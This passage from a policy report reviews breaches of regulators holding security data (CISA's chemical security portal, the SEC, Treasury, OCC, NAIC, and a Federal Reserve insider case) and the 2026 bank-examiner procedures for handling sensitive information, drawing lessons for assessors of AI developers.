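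## The 2024 intrusion into the US chemical security assessment system

In January 2024 an intruder broke into a system where the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) kept vulnerability assessments in which thousands of chemical plants described their own weaknesses. CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), advises other federal agencies on how to keep intruders out. The breach is the closest known parallel to an attack on an assessor of AI developers, because the documents stolen from EMA were about vaccines and FireEye confirmed losing only tools. CISA found no evidence that the intruder took anything, but it could not rule out a theft.

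### What chemical plants had to submit

The Department of Homeland Security began the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards program in 2007 to keep terrorists from turning industrial chemicals into weapons. By 2023 its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had designated about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk, according to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office. The high-risk facilities had to meet 18 security standards, and CISA was supposed to inspect them every two years.

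Plants filed their paperwork through an online portal called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT). In a letter to facilities after the intrusion, CISA (2024) said the portal held screening surveys, which any site with more than a set amount of a listed chemical had to complete. Each survey gave the type of chemical, how the site stored it and the layout of the ground. An attacker with all the surveys could search for plants that held a particular chemical and pick the easiest to approach.

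High-risk plants also had to write a security vulnerability assessment. The regulations (eCFR; Code of Federal Regulations, 2022) required it to cover the plant's layers of protection, its potential weaknesses, how well its countermeasures worked and how likely an attack was to succeed. An attacker would otherwise have to work all this out by watching the site. Some plants may also have admitted to poor training or a lack of resources.

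Each plant then submitted a site security plan describing its existing and planned security measures. An attacker could infer from a planned measure, as from the repair deadline in the invented assessment file, that a gap existed and might soon close.

The fourth kind of submission was a list of people with access to restricted areas, whom DHS checked against the government's terrorist watchlist. DHS told GAO that it had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist. CSAT held records on 506,191 people. Every record included a full name and date of birth, but fewer than 1 percent included details such as a passport number. A spy could use the records to choose employees to recruit or impersonate.

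The portal's user accounts also contained the names, job titles and work phone numbers of the people who prepared the security documents. These details would be useful to a caller posing as a CISA inspector. An analyst quoted in WaterISAC's *CISA Issues Notification of Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Cybersecurity Intrusion* noted that phone scammers had recently been impersonating CISA employees.

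The intrusion may have exposed CISA's own inspection findings. According to the Department of Homeland Security's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS)* (2016), the agency had integrated its inspectors' case management system into the CSAT group of applications. That system stored correspondence with plants and information inspectors gathered in person. Inspectors sometimes found serious problems, such as intrusion alarms that nobody monitored. CISA did not list these case files among the records the intruder might have reached, and it has not said publicly whether they were safe.

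DHS told Congress that "much of this information may be publicly available". That may be true of a plant's location and the chemicals it uses, but a plant's own estimate of how likely an attack was to succeed is very unlikely to be public. The government had created a legal category, Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information, to restrict access to such material.

### Entry through a remote-access appliance

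The intruder got in through Ivanti Connect Secure, a device that lets people log in to a private network remotely. CISA had been following reports of flaws in Ivanti's products since early January, and on January 19 it ordered federal agencies to protect themselves. Its director, Jen Easterly, later told Senator Charles Grassley that CISA had "rapidly complied" with the order on its own systems. But CISA dates the intrusion to January 23–26, starting four days after the order, and Easterly did not explain how the intruder still got in.

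The intruder installed a webshell, a program that accepts commands over the internet, on the Ivanti device and used it several times over two days. CISA learned of the problem on January 25 and 26 from a security researcher and one of its vendors, then took the system offline and began an investigation. It told the plants only that it had "identified potentially malicious activity", but it seems to have needed outsiders to find the intrusion, whereas FireEye had caught its intruder through its own alerts. The intruder had also compromised a second system, CISA Gateway, and Grassley feared that this could expose information about the operation of critical infrastructure.

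Nobody has publicly identified the intruder. DHS told Congress that the tactics were consistent with earlier warnings about state-sponsored attackers and Ivanti devices. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the security firm Mandiant had linked Ivanti intrusions that January to a Chinese espionage group. It is plausible that a state was behind the intrusion, but several groups can exploit the same flaw.

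### Five months before the plants heard

The public first learned of the intrusion in March, from The Record's *CISA forced to take two systems offline last month after Ivanti compromise*. A CISA spokesperson told the outlet there was "no operational impact at this time". DHS classed the intrusion as a major incident on March 25 and notified Congress four days later. CISA's letters to the plants are dated June 20, almost five months after it discovered the intruder. Some newer notification rules allow only 72 hours. Chemical Facility Security News (2024), a trade blog, reported that CISA was emailing facilities in batches and expected to finish by June 24.

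DHS based its classification on the personal information in the system. Its privacy team then rated the risk of harm to the people in the database as moderate. DHS did not give Congress a similar rating for the plants, whose security plans were in the same system. An AI developer's security file might name only forty employees, so a law written to protect personal data might not require an assessor to report the file's loss. The developer would do better to require notification in its contract with the assessor.

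Reaching the vetted employees was even harder because CISA had no authority to collect their addresses. It asked plants to pass on the warning voluntarily and prepared a letter addressed to the employees (CISA, 2024). Cybersecurity Dive reported that the agency had notified organizations representing more than 100,000 people, about a fifth of those in the database. Some of the data was more than ten years old, and many of the agency's emails bounced.

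The plants that did hear about the intrusion received little practical advice. CISA encouraged them to maintain their security, fix weaknesses "according to their normal procedures" and change any reused passwords. At a webinar in July, Kelly Murray, the CISA official in charge of chemical security, said that each company would have to judge its own level of risk. But a plant manager could hardly decide whether to change the guards' routine or move a tank without knowing whether someone had read the plant's security plan.

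### "No evidence of theft"

CISA told the plants in June that its investigation had found "no evidence of exfiltration of data", meaning no sign that anyone had copied data out of the system. DHS had given Congress the same finding in April, but added that CISA had limited visibility into the "antiquated" system and so could not "disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". CISA left this qualification out of its letters to the plants. It is public because Grassley (2025) attached the DHS notice to a letter of his own.

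How reassuring a clean investigation is depends on how likely the investigators were to notice a theft if one had happened. Suppose they thought beforehand that the chance of theft was *p*, and that their logs would reveal a theft with probability *d*. If they find no trace, and the logs never give false alarms, the remaining chance of theft is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

Suppose, for illustration, that *p*, the chance of theft before investigators check the logs, is 50 percent. If the logs would catch 95 percent of thefts, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 5 percent. If they would catch only 20 percent, the chance falls only to about 44 percent, and the investigators have learned almost nothing. Investigators could truthfully report "no evidence of theft" in either case. CISA has not said how much of the intruder's activity its logs would have captured.

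CISA's second argument was that it had encrypted everything in CSAT, but it found copies of the encryption keys inside the CSAT environment. DHS told Congress that the system's design would have made the keys invisible to the intruder, and CISA told the plants that the keys were "hidden from the type of access the threat actor had". This claim is about how the system should have worked, and it relies on knowing what access the intruder had, which is harder to establish with limited logs.

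Encryption also does little against an intruder who can log in as a legitimate user, because the system decrypts documents for its users. An attendee at the webinar asked whether the hackers could have taken screenshots. Murray replied that CISA had no evidence they had moved beyond the Ivanti device to a page they could capture. "We hope that our security measures worked," she said. "We have no evidence to state that they did not."

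It seems fairly unlikely that the intruder stole readable security plans. The intruder would have had to get past the Ivanti device and the controls between applications, then find the encryption keys or a working login, apparently within a few days. But the plants had to rely on CISA's judgment, and CISA was less confident in it than its letters suggested.

Better records could have shown what the intruders accessed. After its own breach, the European Medicines Agency eventually used its access logs to tell each company which documents had been opened. An assessor of AI developers could keep a similar log on a separate machine that an intruder in the main system cannot alter.

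### Data that outlived the program

The chemical program's legal authority expired on July 28, 2023, six months before the intrusion. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend the program, but a senator blocked the bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). CISA closed the online portal for enrolling employees in the vetting program, but CSAT still held information that plants had submitted since June 2007, and an intruder could still reach its remote-access device.

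CISA had reasons to keep the records. The Department of Homeland Security's *Request for Records Disposition Authority* (2007) set a retention period for screening surveys and vulnerability assessments of ten years after a facility became inactive. If the program's end made every facility inactive, CISA would have held the last records until 2033. The agency also hoped that Congress would revive the program. In a September 2024 notice quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2024), it said people might still need access to "historical government records". CISA officials told GAO that the program's data had helped them draft an assessment of risks to the chemical industry, which they completed in February 2025.

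None of these reasons for keeping a copy required it to be reachable from the internet. Once plants had stopped filing, CISA could have moved the records to a disconnected archive, much as the Internal Revenue Service had kept its SolarWinds server offline. The records would have been less convenient to use, but staff no longer needed them for inspections.

Some of the personal data did not need to reach CISA. The program had let plants meet the vetting requirement by checking badges on site, if the badges were issued by another federal program that screened people for terrorist ties. A plant that relied on these badges had less reason to send CISA its employees' names.

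The end of the program also made it harder to limit the damage from a leak. CISA still held descriptions of the plants' weaknesses, but its *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* acknowledged that it could no longer inspect plants or require them to carry out their security plans. The agency's chemical security staff fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. Industry representatives told GAO that plant owners no longer knew whom to contact at CISA. If proof of a theft emerged now, CISA would have few people to warn the plants and could not require them to respond.

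GAO asked for program data, including the number of inspections and violations. The government had accepted the risk of keeping the program's records, but three years after the program ended, CISA no longer had this data in a readily accessible form, and GAO judged it too unreliable to use. It is not clear whether the security plans still exist.

An AI evaluation program could end just as suddenly if a law expired or a contract lapsed. Someone should decide at the start who will delete or move the files if that happens, and retention rules can make this a routine duty. CISA was also slow to plan for the end of another program. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) covers a system whose underlying law was about to expire.

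### Unanswered questions from Congress

Grassley first wrote to CISA about the intrusion in July 2024. Easterly replied in August that CISA had seen no indication of improper access to any records, and that it had itself assessed both compromised systems before authorizing their use. In March 2025 Grassley complained that the agency had ignored four of his questions and only partly answered three others. He had asked for the results of the forensic investigation but had not received them. No public reply to that letter or inspector general's report on the intrusion has appeared.

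In June 2026 Grassley (2026) wrote to CISA about a separate exposure, in which a contractor's employee had reportedly left CISA passwords and cloud access keys in a public code repository named "Private-CISA". The keys reportedly worked for 48 hours after the repository went offline. CISA said there was "no indication" that anyone had compromised sensitive data, but reportedly would not say whether it had seen evidence of a breach. Grassley also wrote that the 2024 attack had "released" critical information about US infrastructure, though nobody has shown that it did.

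## Intrusions and insiders at financial regulators

Financial regulators hold confidential files on thousands of companies, and intruders have wanted them for different reasons. The US government blamed China for a 2024 break-in at the Treasury Department, and prosecutors accused a former Federal Reserve adviser of passing secrets to China. Criminals breached the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2016 and stole from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC) in 2026. Nobody has publicly identified the intruder who read bank supervisors' email at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC).

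As far as is known, the thieves mostly took financial and economic information. The OCC case matters most for AI developers because banks describe their security weaknesses to the agency, and the emails may have included some of those descriptions.

| Regulator | Attacker | Way in | Length of access | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Criminals | Flaw in the filing system | About May to October 2016 | Companies' unpublished results |
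| Treasury | Chinese state-backed group, according to the US government | Support vendor's stolen key | Start not public; discovered December 2024 | Unclassified documents |
| OCC | Unknown | Administrative service account | About 21 months, to February 2025 | About 150,000 emails |
| NAIC | ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Unknown flaw in Oracle software | Probably two weeks or less, to June 2026 | Credit ratings, public filings, technical logs |
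| Federal Reserve | Insider, according to prosecutors | Access that came with the job | From at least 2018, according to prosecutors | Economic data and policy discussions |

### The SEC's filing system

Public companies file their financial reports through EDGAR, an online system run by the SEC. They could send a test filing first to check that the system would accept it, and some test filings contained unannounced earnings results. According to the SEC's civil complaint of January 2019, a Ukrainian hacker got around EDGAR's login controls and copied these filings between May and October 2016. Traders working with the hacker bought and sold shares ahead of at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million.

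According to prosecutors in a parallel criminal case, the hackers copied a test filing one afternoon in May 2016, about six minutes after a company uploaded it. Traders then bought about $2.4 million worth of the company's shares, and the company announced record earnings within half an hour of the upload. The stolen file lost almost all its value once the earnings were public, whereas a stolen layout of an AI developer's data center would stay valuable for longer.

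The SEC noticed the intrusion in 2016 and patched the flaw, but it did not learn until August 2017 that someone might have traded on the stolen files. It disclosed the intrusion the next month. Investigators could compare records of the trades with the stolen files.

### The Treasury's support vendor

The Treasury's intruders got in through BeyondTrust, whose software lets technicians control employees' computers remotely to fix them. They obtained a digital key that BeyondTrust used to secure the service, then accessed Treasury workstations remotely. BeyondTrust counted 17 affected customers, according to The Stack. It warned the Treasury on December 8, 2024, and at the end of the month the department told Congress that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, which China denied.

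The intruders reached some unclassified documents and the computer of Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary. They took about 50 unclassified files from her machine, according to CPO Magazine's *Hackers Lurked in US Bank Regulator’s Systems for Over a Year* (2025). In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned a Shanghai-based hacker over the intrusion and said he was affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security.

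The choice of targets also points to espionage. SC Media's *Over 150K Treasury OCC emails compromised in almost two-year breach* reports that the group, known as Silk Typhoon, went after the Treasury's sanctions office and the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. The sanctions office's files might reveal which Chinese companies it planned to penalize.

The investment committee reviews foreign purchases of US businesses for security risks. When a company formally notifies the committee of a deal, the rules ask it to include any cybersecurity plan for its networks and data. There is no public evidence that the intruders took such a plan. But an AI developer that accepts foreign investment could have details of its defenses in a government file even if it has never hired an assessor.

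Intrusions through remote support software are hard to spot because it is meant to let outsiders control employees' computers. An assessor could leave it off the machines that hold its findings and have a technician come to the office when one breaks.

### Bank supervisors' email at the OCC

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), an independent bureau of the Treasury, supervises more than 1,000 banks with over $16 trillion in assets. On February 11, 2025, a Microsoft security team told the agency that a service account was interacting with staff mailboxes in unusual ways. Service accounts are used by software, so employees are unlikely to notice when someone else uses one. The account had administrative privileges and could open other people's mail. In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) said the logins came through a commercial virtual private network, which hides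 a user's location. The agency confirmed on February 12 that the access was unauthorized and disabled the account the same day.

Mandiant and CrowdStrike found no sign that the intruder had moved from email into the OCC's other systems, but the email was valuable enough by itself. *Hackers spied on 100 U.S. bank regulators' emails for over a year* (Murphy and Bleiberg, 2025) reports that the intruder could read about 103 mailboxes, including those of senior deputy comptrollers and international banking supervisors. The intruder had access to roughly 150,000 messages, some with attachments.

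The mailboxes contained material that banks had sent for their examinations, so an AI developer that asked an assessor only about its document store would miss a large part of the risk. Lisa Sotto, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Sagalow (2025) that the OCC should have moved some information to a more secure archive, but that this is extremely difficult to do consistently when people email so much. An assessor with five clients has an easier task than an agency with a thousand, and could forbid staff to email findings.

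Published accounts differ on when the access began. Murphy and Bleiberg give May 2023, citing the OCC's draft letter to Congress. An earlier version of their story, carried by Claims Journal (2025), gives June 2023, citing an unnamed person. A law firm's summary, WBK's *OCC Reports Major Cybersecurity Breach to Congress* (2025), gives May 2024 without citing a source.

May 2023 is the best supported start date, since it comes from the OCC's draft. The 2024 date is probably a mistake, because it would make the intrusion nine months long, and Bloomberg's sources said it had lasted more than a year. The OCC wrote to the banks in April 2025 that it had confirmed the dates of the compromise, but did not give them. If the draft is right, the intruder could read the supervisors' email for about 21 months.

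The culprit is still unknown, and SecurityWeek noted that it is unclear whether the intrusion was connected to Silk Typhoon's attacks on the rest of the Treasury. The intruders quietly read email for 21 months without demanding money, which looks more like espionage than crime, but criminals could also have profited from early knowledge of a bank's troubles, as the hackers who breached the SEC did from unpublished earnings.

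### Deficiencies and accountability

In its first public notice, on February 26, the OCC (2025) reported a "limited number" of affected email accounts and no indication of any impact on the financial sector. On April 8 it notified Congress of a major incident and announced that the emails included "highly sensitive information" about banks' financial condition (OCC, 2025).

In the April announcement, Rodney Hood, the acting comptroller, was unusually critical of his own agency. He said "long-held organizational and structural deficiencies" had contributed to the breach, and promised "full accountability" for the vulnerabilities and for "any missed internal findings". The last phrase suggests that staff may have reported a relevant weakness before Microsoft did, though Hood did not say what it was.

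An earlier audit, the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OCC’s Network and Systems Security Controls Were Deficient* (fiscal year 2014), also found faults. It appeared more than nine years before the intrusion began, so it does not prove that the same faults remained. No inspector general's report on the 2025 breach appears to be public, and the OCC does not appear to have publicly blamed any individual.

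In July 2024, the OCC published a report on its cybersecurity. By then, the intruder had probably been reading the agency's email for over a year. In the report, as quoted by The Stack, the OCC claimed to run a "comprehensive information security and cyber protection program" that protected sensitive supervisory information, among other things. The agency may well have believed this. An AI developer given a similar assurance by an assessor should ask who last tested the assessor's email system and what they found.

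The OCC has since reorganized and given its technology and security office a higher standing, according to The National CIO Review's *Banks Pull Back After OCC Hack, Now the Regulator Is Rethinking Security*. The agency's annual report to Congress, *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2025), already described round-the-clock defense and continuous monitoring of network traffic. *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026) added continuing work with three outside security firms, stricter Microsoft 365 settings that follow a CISA standard, and alerts when those settings change.

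### The banks' response

*Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* (Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that some banks learned how serious the breach was from Bloomberg's reporting in April. Hood's letter to chief executives followed on April 14, which was 61 days after the OCC confirmed the intrusion. The OCC requires banks to notify it of a serious computer incident within 36 hours.

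Robertson and colleagues reported that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon had stopped sending the OCC information electronically. Banking Dive cites a Wall Street Journal report that Bank of America had also paused, but Bursztynsky, in *Major U.S. banks pause data sharing with this federal bureau*, says it was working to send data through electronic channels it considered more secure. Both could be true if the bank stopped using one channel while it set up another. Citigroup continued to share data. It was under closer supervision than its peers because of a consent order, a binding agreement with the OCC to correct problems, and may have felt less free to refuse.

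The banks feared losing details of their cybersecurity as well as financial data. They regularly give the OCC reports on their protections and assessments of their vulnerabilities, and the OCC's examination results describe whether their security meets the agency's requirements. US bank regulators treat such non-public material as confidential supervisory information, a legal category that restricts who may see it, but the legal restriction does not stop an intruder with administrator privileges.

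Some banks also share the content of National Security Letters, in which the government demands records for secret investigations. A foreign intelligence service could use these letters to learn which of its agents were under suspicion. An AI developer's security file could hold a similar secret if it described an investigation into an employee the company suspected of spying.

By mid-April the OCC had not told the banks whether the hacked emails included information about their cybersecurity, and it does not appear to have said publicly since. The agency promised to tell each bank if the intruder had accessed information specific to that bank. It also offered all of them a list of the email domains in the compromised messages, so that they could work out what they had sent. A bank with a complete record of what it had given the OCC could do this much more easily, so an AI developer should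 keep such a record for every assessor.

David Weber, a former OCC lawyer, told Robertson and colleagues that the banks' refusal signaled "a fundamental breakdown" of the agency's examination authority. Carleton Goss, another former OCC lawyer, told Sagalow that he did not think the banks were "crazy", since they also owed confidentiality to other parties. Goss's view seems more persuasive for a short pause. The OCC could still supervise the banks because its on-site examiners kept their access to documents there. If an AI developer's evaluators worked entirely over the internet, withholding data after a breach would stop the evaluation.

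In June 2025, SIFMA (2025), which represents securities firms, and three other trade groups wrote to the Treasury secretary about the breach. They complained that some examiners still expected sensitive data through the existing channels while OCC headquarters was investigating. They also objected to pressure to reconnect. The OCC had provided independent attestations for some systems, but the groups argued that a bank forced to reconnect early could violate its own rules for deciding when a supplier is safe.

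The groups asked regulators to delete highly sensitive information they already held and to let firms keep material such as penetration test results on their own systems. Bank regulators addressed how such material is handled in a joint statement in July 2026. The letter also proposed that the examiners who review banks' cybersecurity should review their own agencies' systems, which would use expertise the government already has at little cost.

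SIFMA and the other groups have an interest in sending regulators less information, and the same letter asks for fewer examinations, but their figures still describe a real problem of aggregation. Bank staff reported about 100 requests for information before an examination and another 75 to 100 during it, a quarter of which duplicated requests from other agencies. Each duplicate puts the same secret on another agency's network, so an intruder can steal it from whichever agency protects it least.

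### ShinyHunters and the insurance commissioners

State insurance regulators in the US share data systems through the NAIC, a non-profit association. On June 11, 2026, the NAIC found that someone had broken into its PeopleSoft software, an Oracle product it uses mainly for internal financial reporting (NAIC, 2026). The intruders obtained information there that let them into some of its data storage.

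ShinyHunters began exploiting the PeopleSoft flaw on May 27 and compromised more than 100 organizations before Oracle released an emergency update on June 10, according to SC Media's *NAIC confirms cyberattack after ShinyHunters claims 3.1TB data theft* (2026). The thieves were therefore probably inside the NAIC for two weeks at most. The NAIC seems to have been one victim of a broad campaign, and there is no sign that ShinyHunters chose it for its regulatory files. Criminals could steal findings from an assessor of AI developers in the same way, and might then sell them to a state.

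ShinyHunters and the NAIC disagree about what was stolen. ShinyHunters claimed to have taken 3.1 terabytes of data, including insurers' filings, credit rating files, cloud logs, system configurations and personal information. It also claimed to have technology from several of the NAIC's regulatory filing systems. The NAIC says the thieves took financial statements that were already public, credit ratings of insurers' investments, and some routine technical data such as outdated logs. It denies that they took personal data or compromised the filing systems.

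| Date in 2026 | The NAIC's position |
|---|---|
| June 18 | Still assessing whether anyone took data |
| June 23 | Ratings and public filings taken; no personal information accessed; thieves probably exaggerating |
| June 25 | Thieves have published data, possibly including technical logs; "no current evidence" that personal information was affected |
| July 2 | Technical data confirmed as taken; still no evidence of access to personal information |

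The NAIC's account is probably closer to the truth. The association had outside experts examine its systems, and it could compare its records with the files the thieves published. ShinyHunters had reason to exaggerate while it could still hope for a ransom. But the NAIC made its firmest denial about personal information on June 23, before it had seen the published files, and later said only that it had no current evidence. It also had to add the technical data it had left out that day. The NAIC did not say in its updates how many terabytes the thieves took.

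The ratings the NAIC described measure the risk of investments such as bonds. Poireault (2026) instead wrote that the breach had exposed "US citizens’ credit rating data". The article's title, *US Federal Insurance Regulator Confirms Data Breach Via Oracle Flaw*, also implies that the NAIC is a federal regulator, but the association serves state regulators.

Some of the ratings were confidential. A rating agency may assess a private investment for its owner without publishing the result, and the NAIC requires agencies to send it such ratings. Kroll Bond Rating Agency learned on June 26, 15 days after the NAIC found the intrusion, that the thieves had exported its unpublished ratings (KBRA, 2026). Fitch Ratings also confirmed that the breach affected data it had submitted, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The NAIC says that the thieves did not get the reports explaining the ratings, which would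 have revealed much more than the ratings themselves.

The logs and configurations are the only security details known to have been stolen. They describe the NAIC's own systems, so they might help someone attack the NAIC again but would be little help against an insurer.

Moody's and Kroll stopped sending data to the NAIC, just as two of the banks had stopped sending it to the OCC. This time the cutoff also interrupted the regulator's own work. The NAIC uses the agencies' ratings to assign its own risk designations, which help determine how much capital an insurer needs. It suspended the affected designations on June 18 and resumed publishing them on August 17, after giving the agencies third-party assurances about its security.

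Insurers could still complete their second-quarter reports because the NAIC let them use ratings as of June 17. This worked for two months because most ratings change slowly. It would work less well for assessments of an AI developer's security, which can become outdated as soon as the developer connects a new data center.

### The Federal Reserve insider case

In January 2025, federal prosecutors charged a former senior adviser to the Federal Reserve Board, the US central bank's governing body, with conspiring to commit economic espionage. According to the indictment, he had passed information to people working for China's government and security services since at least 2018. They posed as graduate students, and he allegedly met them in Chinese hotel rooms under the pretense of teaching. He received about $450,000 from a Chinese university in 2023 for a part-time professorship. These are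 the prosecutors' allegations and do not prove that he was a spy.

According to the indictment, the information included economic data sets, discussions of tariffs on China, briefing books for the Board's governors and advance details of interest rate decisions. Prosecutors argued that China, which holds a large amount of US government debt, could profit from learning of rate changes early. They did not accuse the adviser of revealing how any bank protected its computers.

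The adviser allegedly took the material without hacking. His job gave him access to some of it, and prosecutors said he asked colleagues for more. He then allegedly emailed it to his personal account or printed it before traveling. In February 2020, more than a year after the alleged leaks began, the Fed's inspector general questioned him about them. Prosecutors also charged him with lying in that interview. He remained at the Fed until 2021.

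The Fed's inspector general returned to the handling of sensitive information in 2026. *Fed officials mishandled sensitive information* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the central bank had failed to prevent critical economic information from reaching "foreign adversaries". The criticism applied to the institution as well as individuals and, like the indictment, concerned economic information rather than the security details of supervised firms.

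In 2023 an employee of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sent confidential records to a personal email account. According to SIFMA, an inspector general's review after the breach found that the bureau did not adequately limit who could open confidential supervisory information. The bureau also had no defined process for warning affected financial institutions, and its guidance did not cover how to decide consequences for the employees responsible.

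Assessors of AI developers employ people whom a foreign service might approach in the same way, and some will have legitimate academic contacts abroad. Insiders also steal security secrets. A manager at the hacking-tool maker Trenchant, for example, sold exploits to a Russian broker. An assessor can let employees see information only about the clients they work on, and can block printing and personal email on the computers that hold findings. Neither measure would stop a tester from telling a foreign contact in person what they remember, such as which of a developer's servers sends no logs.

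## How bank supervisors now review sensitive security findings

On July 16, 2026, three US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), announced a common procedure that lets examiners read a bank's most sensitive documents without taking copies. The change followed the intrusions at the OCC and the Treasury. A week later, financial trade groups published their own proposals, under which banks might keep some test results from examiners. European supervisors use a system in which a public authority follows the test as it happens.

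### The July 2026 joint statement

The agencies describe the procedure in the Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach*. They give four examples of "highly sensitive information":

- network diagrams and other technology schematics
- detailed penetration test results
- technical details of specific weaknesses in information technology controls
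- succession planning

Banks may propose other material. The technical items would cover most of the hypothetical assessment file described earlier, but perhaps not its list of the forty people with access to the weights.

When an examination begins, the examiners tell the bank that it may flag anything it considers highly sensitive. They then discuss each flagged document with the bank's managers and decide whether it is highly sensitive and how to review it. They can read it on the bank's premises, as nuclear inspectors do with some facility designs, or view it remotely on the bank's own system. They can also accept a redacted or summarized version, or take the document under tighter controls on how it is transferred and who can open it.

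An examiner who has read a document at the bank and still concludes that the agency needs it for the supervisory record can obtain a copy with approval from more senior supervisors. A redacted version or summary may be enough if it meets the legal requirements. A bank that disagrees with an examiner's decision can take the matter to its primary federal regulator, although this is usually the agency that employs the examiner.

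Requiring approval for a copy is an improvement on routine uploading, but the agencies promised only to "consider" the alternatives, so an examiner could consider them all and still ask for an upload without breaking the procedure. The trade groups had asked the agencies in 2025 to delete the sensitive files they already held, but the agencies did not promise to do so. In the Federal Reserve's press release *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026), the agencies stressed that examiners would have access to the information "at all times during an examination".

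The American Bankers Association welcomed the announcement. Its head of cybersecurity, Paul Benda, called the agencies' steps "meaningful progress", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026).

Any copies the agencies do take will go onto networks with known faults. Orrick's *OIG reports declining cybersecurity maturity ratings at the Fed and the CFPB* (2026) reports that the Fed's inspector general found the central bank's information security program "no longer effective". One reason was poor protection of confidential supervisory information. Some users could open more of it than their examination assignments seemed to justify, according to American Banker's *Watchdog warns of failures in Fed and CFPB security programs*. The inspector general's audit (Federal Reserve OIG, 2025) suggested giving this information its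 own classification.

### Notice within 72 hours

The agencies also promised to warn affected banks promptly, and within 72 hours at most, of any serious "potential or confirmed" breach of confidential supervisory information. Federal law had set no fixed deadline, and SIFMA complained in its 2025 letter that agencies had to notify private firms only "as expeditiously as practicable and without unreasonable delay". In 2022, a working group of regulators and financial firms formed after the SolarWinds campaign had recommended a 72-hour limit.

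Because of the word "potential", an agency doesn't have to prove a theft before warning anyone. But the 72 hours begin only when the agency has a reasonable basis to believe that a compromise has occurred and has determined which banks it affects. In their press release, the agencies described the deadline as 72 hours "after discovery", and discovery could come much earlier.

The difference would have mattered at the OCC, which confirmed on February 12, 2025 that someone had gained unauthorized access to its email. If the notice period ran from discovery, the banks should have heard by February 15. Under the joint statement, the period might not have started until the OCC had worked out whose information was in about 150,000 messages. The European Medicines Agency needed months for a similar review. An agency could shorten the delay by notifying each bank as it identified it, but the statement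 does not require this. Notice is also "subject to applicable legal considerations", which might include a request from criminal investigators to withhold it.

Deadlines don't help while an intrusion goes unnoticed, and the one at the OCC went unnoticed for about 21 months. Volkova (2026) reports in *Fed watchdog flags gaps in security incident oversight* that in September 2026 the Fed's inspector general found weaknesses in how the central bank identifies and resolves security incidents.

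The agencies also wrote that their statement creates no right that anyone can enforce against them in court. A bank that heard about a breach after three months could complain, but it could not sue based on the promise. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) contrasts this with the binding rule that gives banks 36 hours to report serious incidents to their regulators.

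The contrast is slightly smaller than it looks because the two deadlines cover different events. According to American Banker's *7 data breach reporting rules banks need to understand*, banks must report incidents that materially disrupt or degrade their operations or services, or are reasonably likely to. A spy who read a bank's email for months might disrupt nothing, so the bank might not have to report the intrusion under that rule.

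Late notice can also cause a bank legal trouble. Sagalow noted after the OCC breach that banks might have to make disclosures to the Securities and Exchange Commission, depending on how serious the breach was. A bank cannot judge how serious it was until it knows what the intruder read.

An AI developer can ask for more than the banks received, because it can put the deadline in its contract with the assessor. The deadline should run from when the assessor has good reason to suspect a breach. The assessor should first warn every client with files on the affected system, and can send the details later.

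### What the trade groups proposed

The American Bankers Association, SIFMA and other groups released a guide on July 23 to help banks decide which information needs extra protection, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations release best practices for sharing sensitive data with regulators* (2026). The guide, SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026), draws on a survey of financial institutions and discussions with them. It describes three ways for a bank to give sensitive information to a regulator.

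In a direct transfer, the bank uploads a file to the regulator's portal, emails it or hands over a paper copy. The groups accept that this will sometimes happen, but they want a written agreement beforehand on where the regulator will store the file, who can open it and how the regulator will dispose of it.

Under firm-controlled access, the document stays with the bank. Examiners view it through an application that logs each view and restricts copying, watch a bank employee's shared screen, or read it on a bank device in the bank's offices. The groups want this to be the usual method for most sensitive material.

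In an oral briefing, the bank's staff describe the material without handing over any documents. This leaves fewer documents for a spy to steal, but examiners still take notes. The groups warn that meeting notes and later emails need the same care as the documents.

The guide also suggests ways to reduce what a regulator receives, such as sending a sample after the examiner has viewed the full data set at the bank. Some of its suggestions are weaker, including the advice to send screenshots instead of editable files because data is harder to extract from them. A spy can read a screenshot of a network diagram as easily as the original, and ordinary software can turn an image of text back into text.

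The groups' strictest advice concerns banks' most sensitive security data. They write that penetration test and red team results, detailed network diagrams, internet addresses, discussions of controls and data center locations "should not be shared externally". An appendix to the guide adds a condition, advising banks to withhold such material when it "would pose significant operational risks if exploited". That condition may not change much in practice, since almost any serious unrepaired weakness would meet it.

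It is unclear whether "externally" rules out letting an examiner read the material inside the bank. If it doesn't, the main difference between the groups and the agencies is that the groups oppose copying these documents. If it does, examiners would never see some of the best evidence about a bank's defenses. The guide notes that some institutions already choose not to share security information and calls for "preserving firm-level discretion over the most sensitive materials". Under the joint statement, by contrast, the examiners decide how to handle a document, and the bank can only appeal.

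### What examiners would lose

Suppose a red team hired by a bank reaches the payment system through an old supplier account and rates the weakness as critical. At an oral briefing, the bank's security chief tells the examiner that the team found "a supplier access issue" and that the bank has fixed it.

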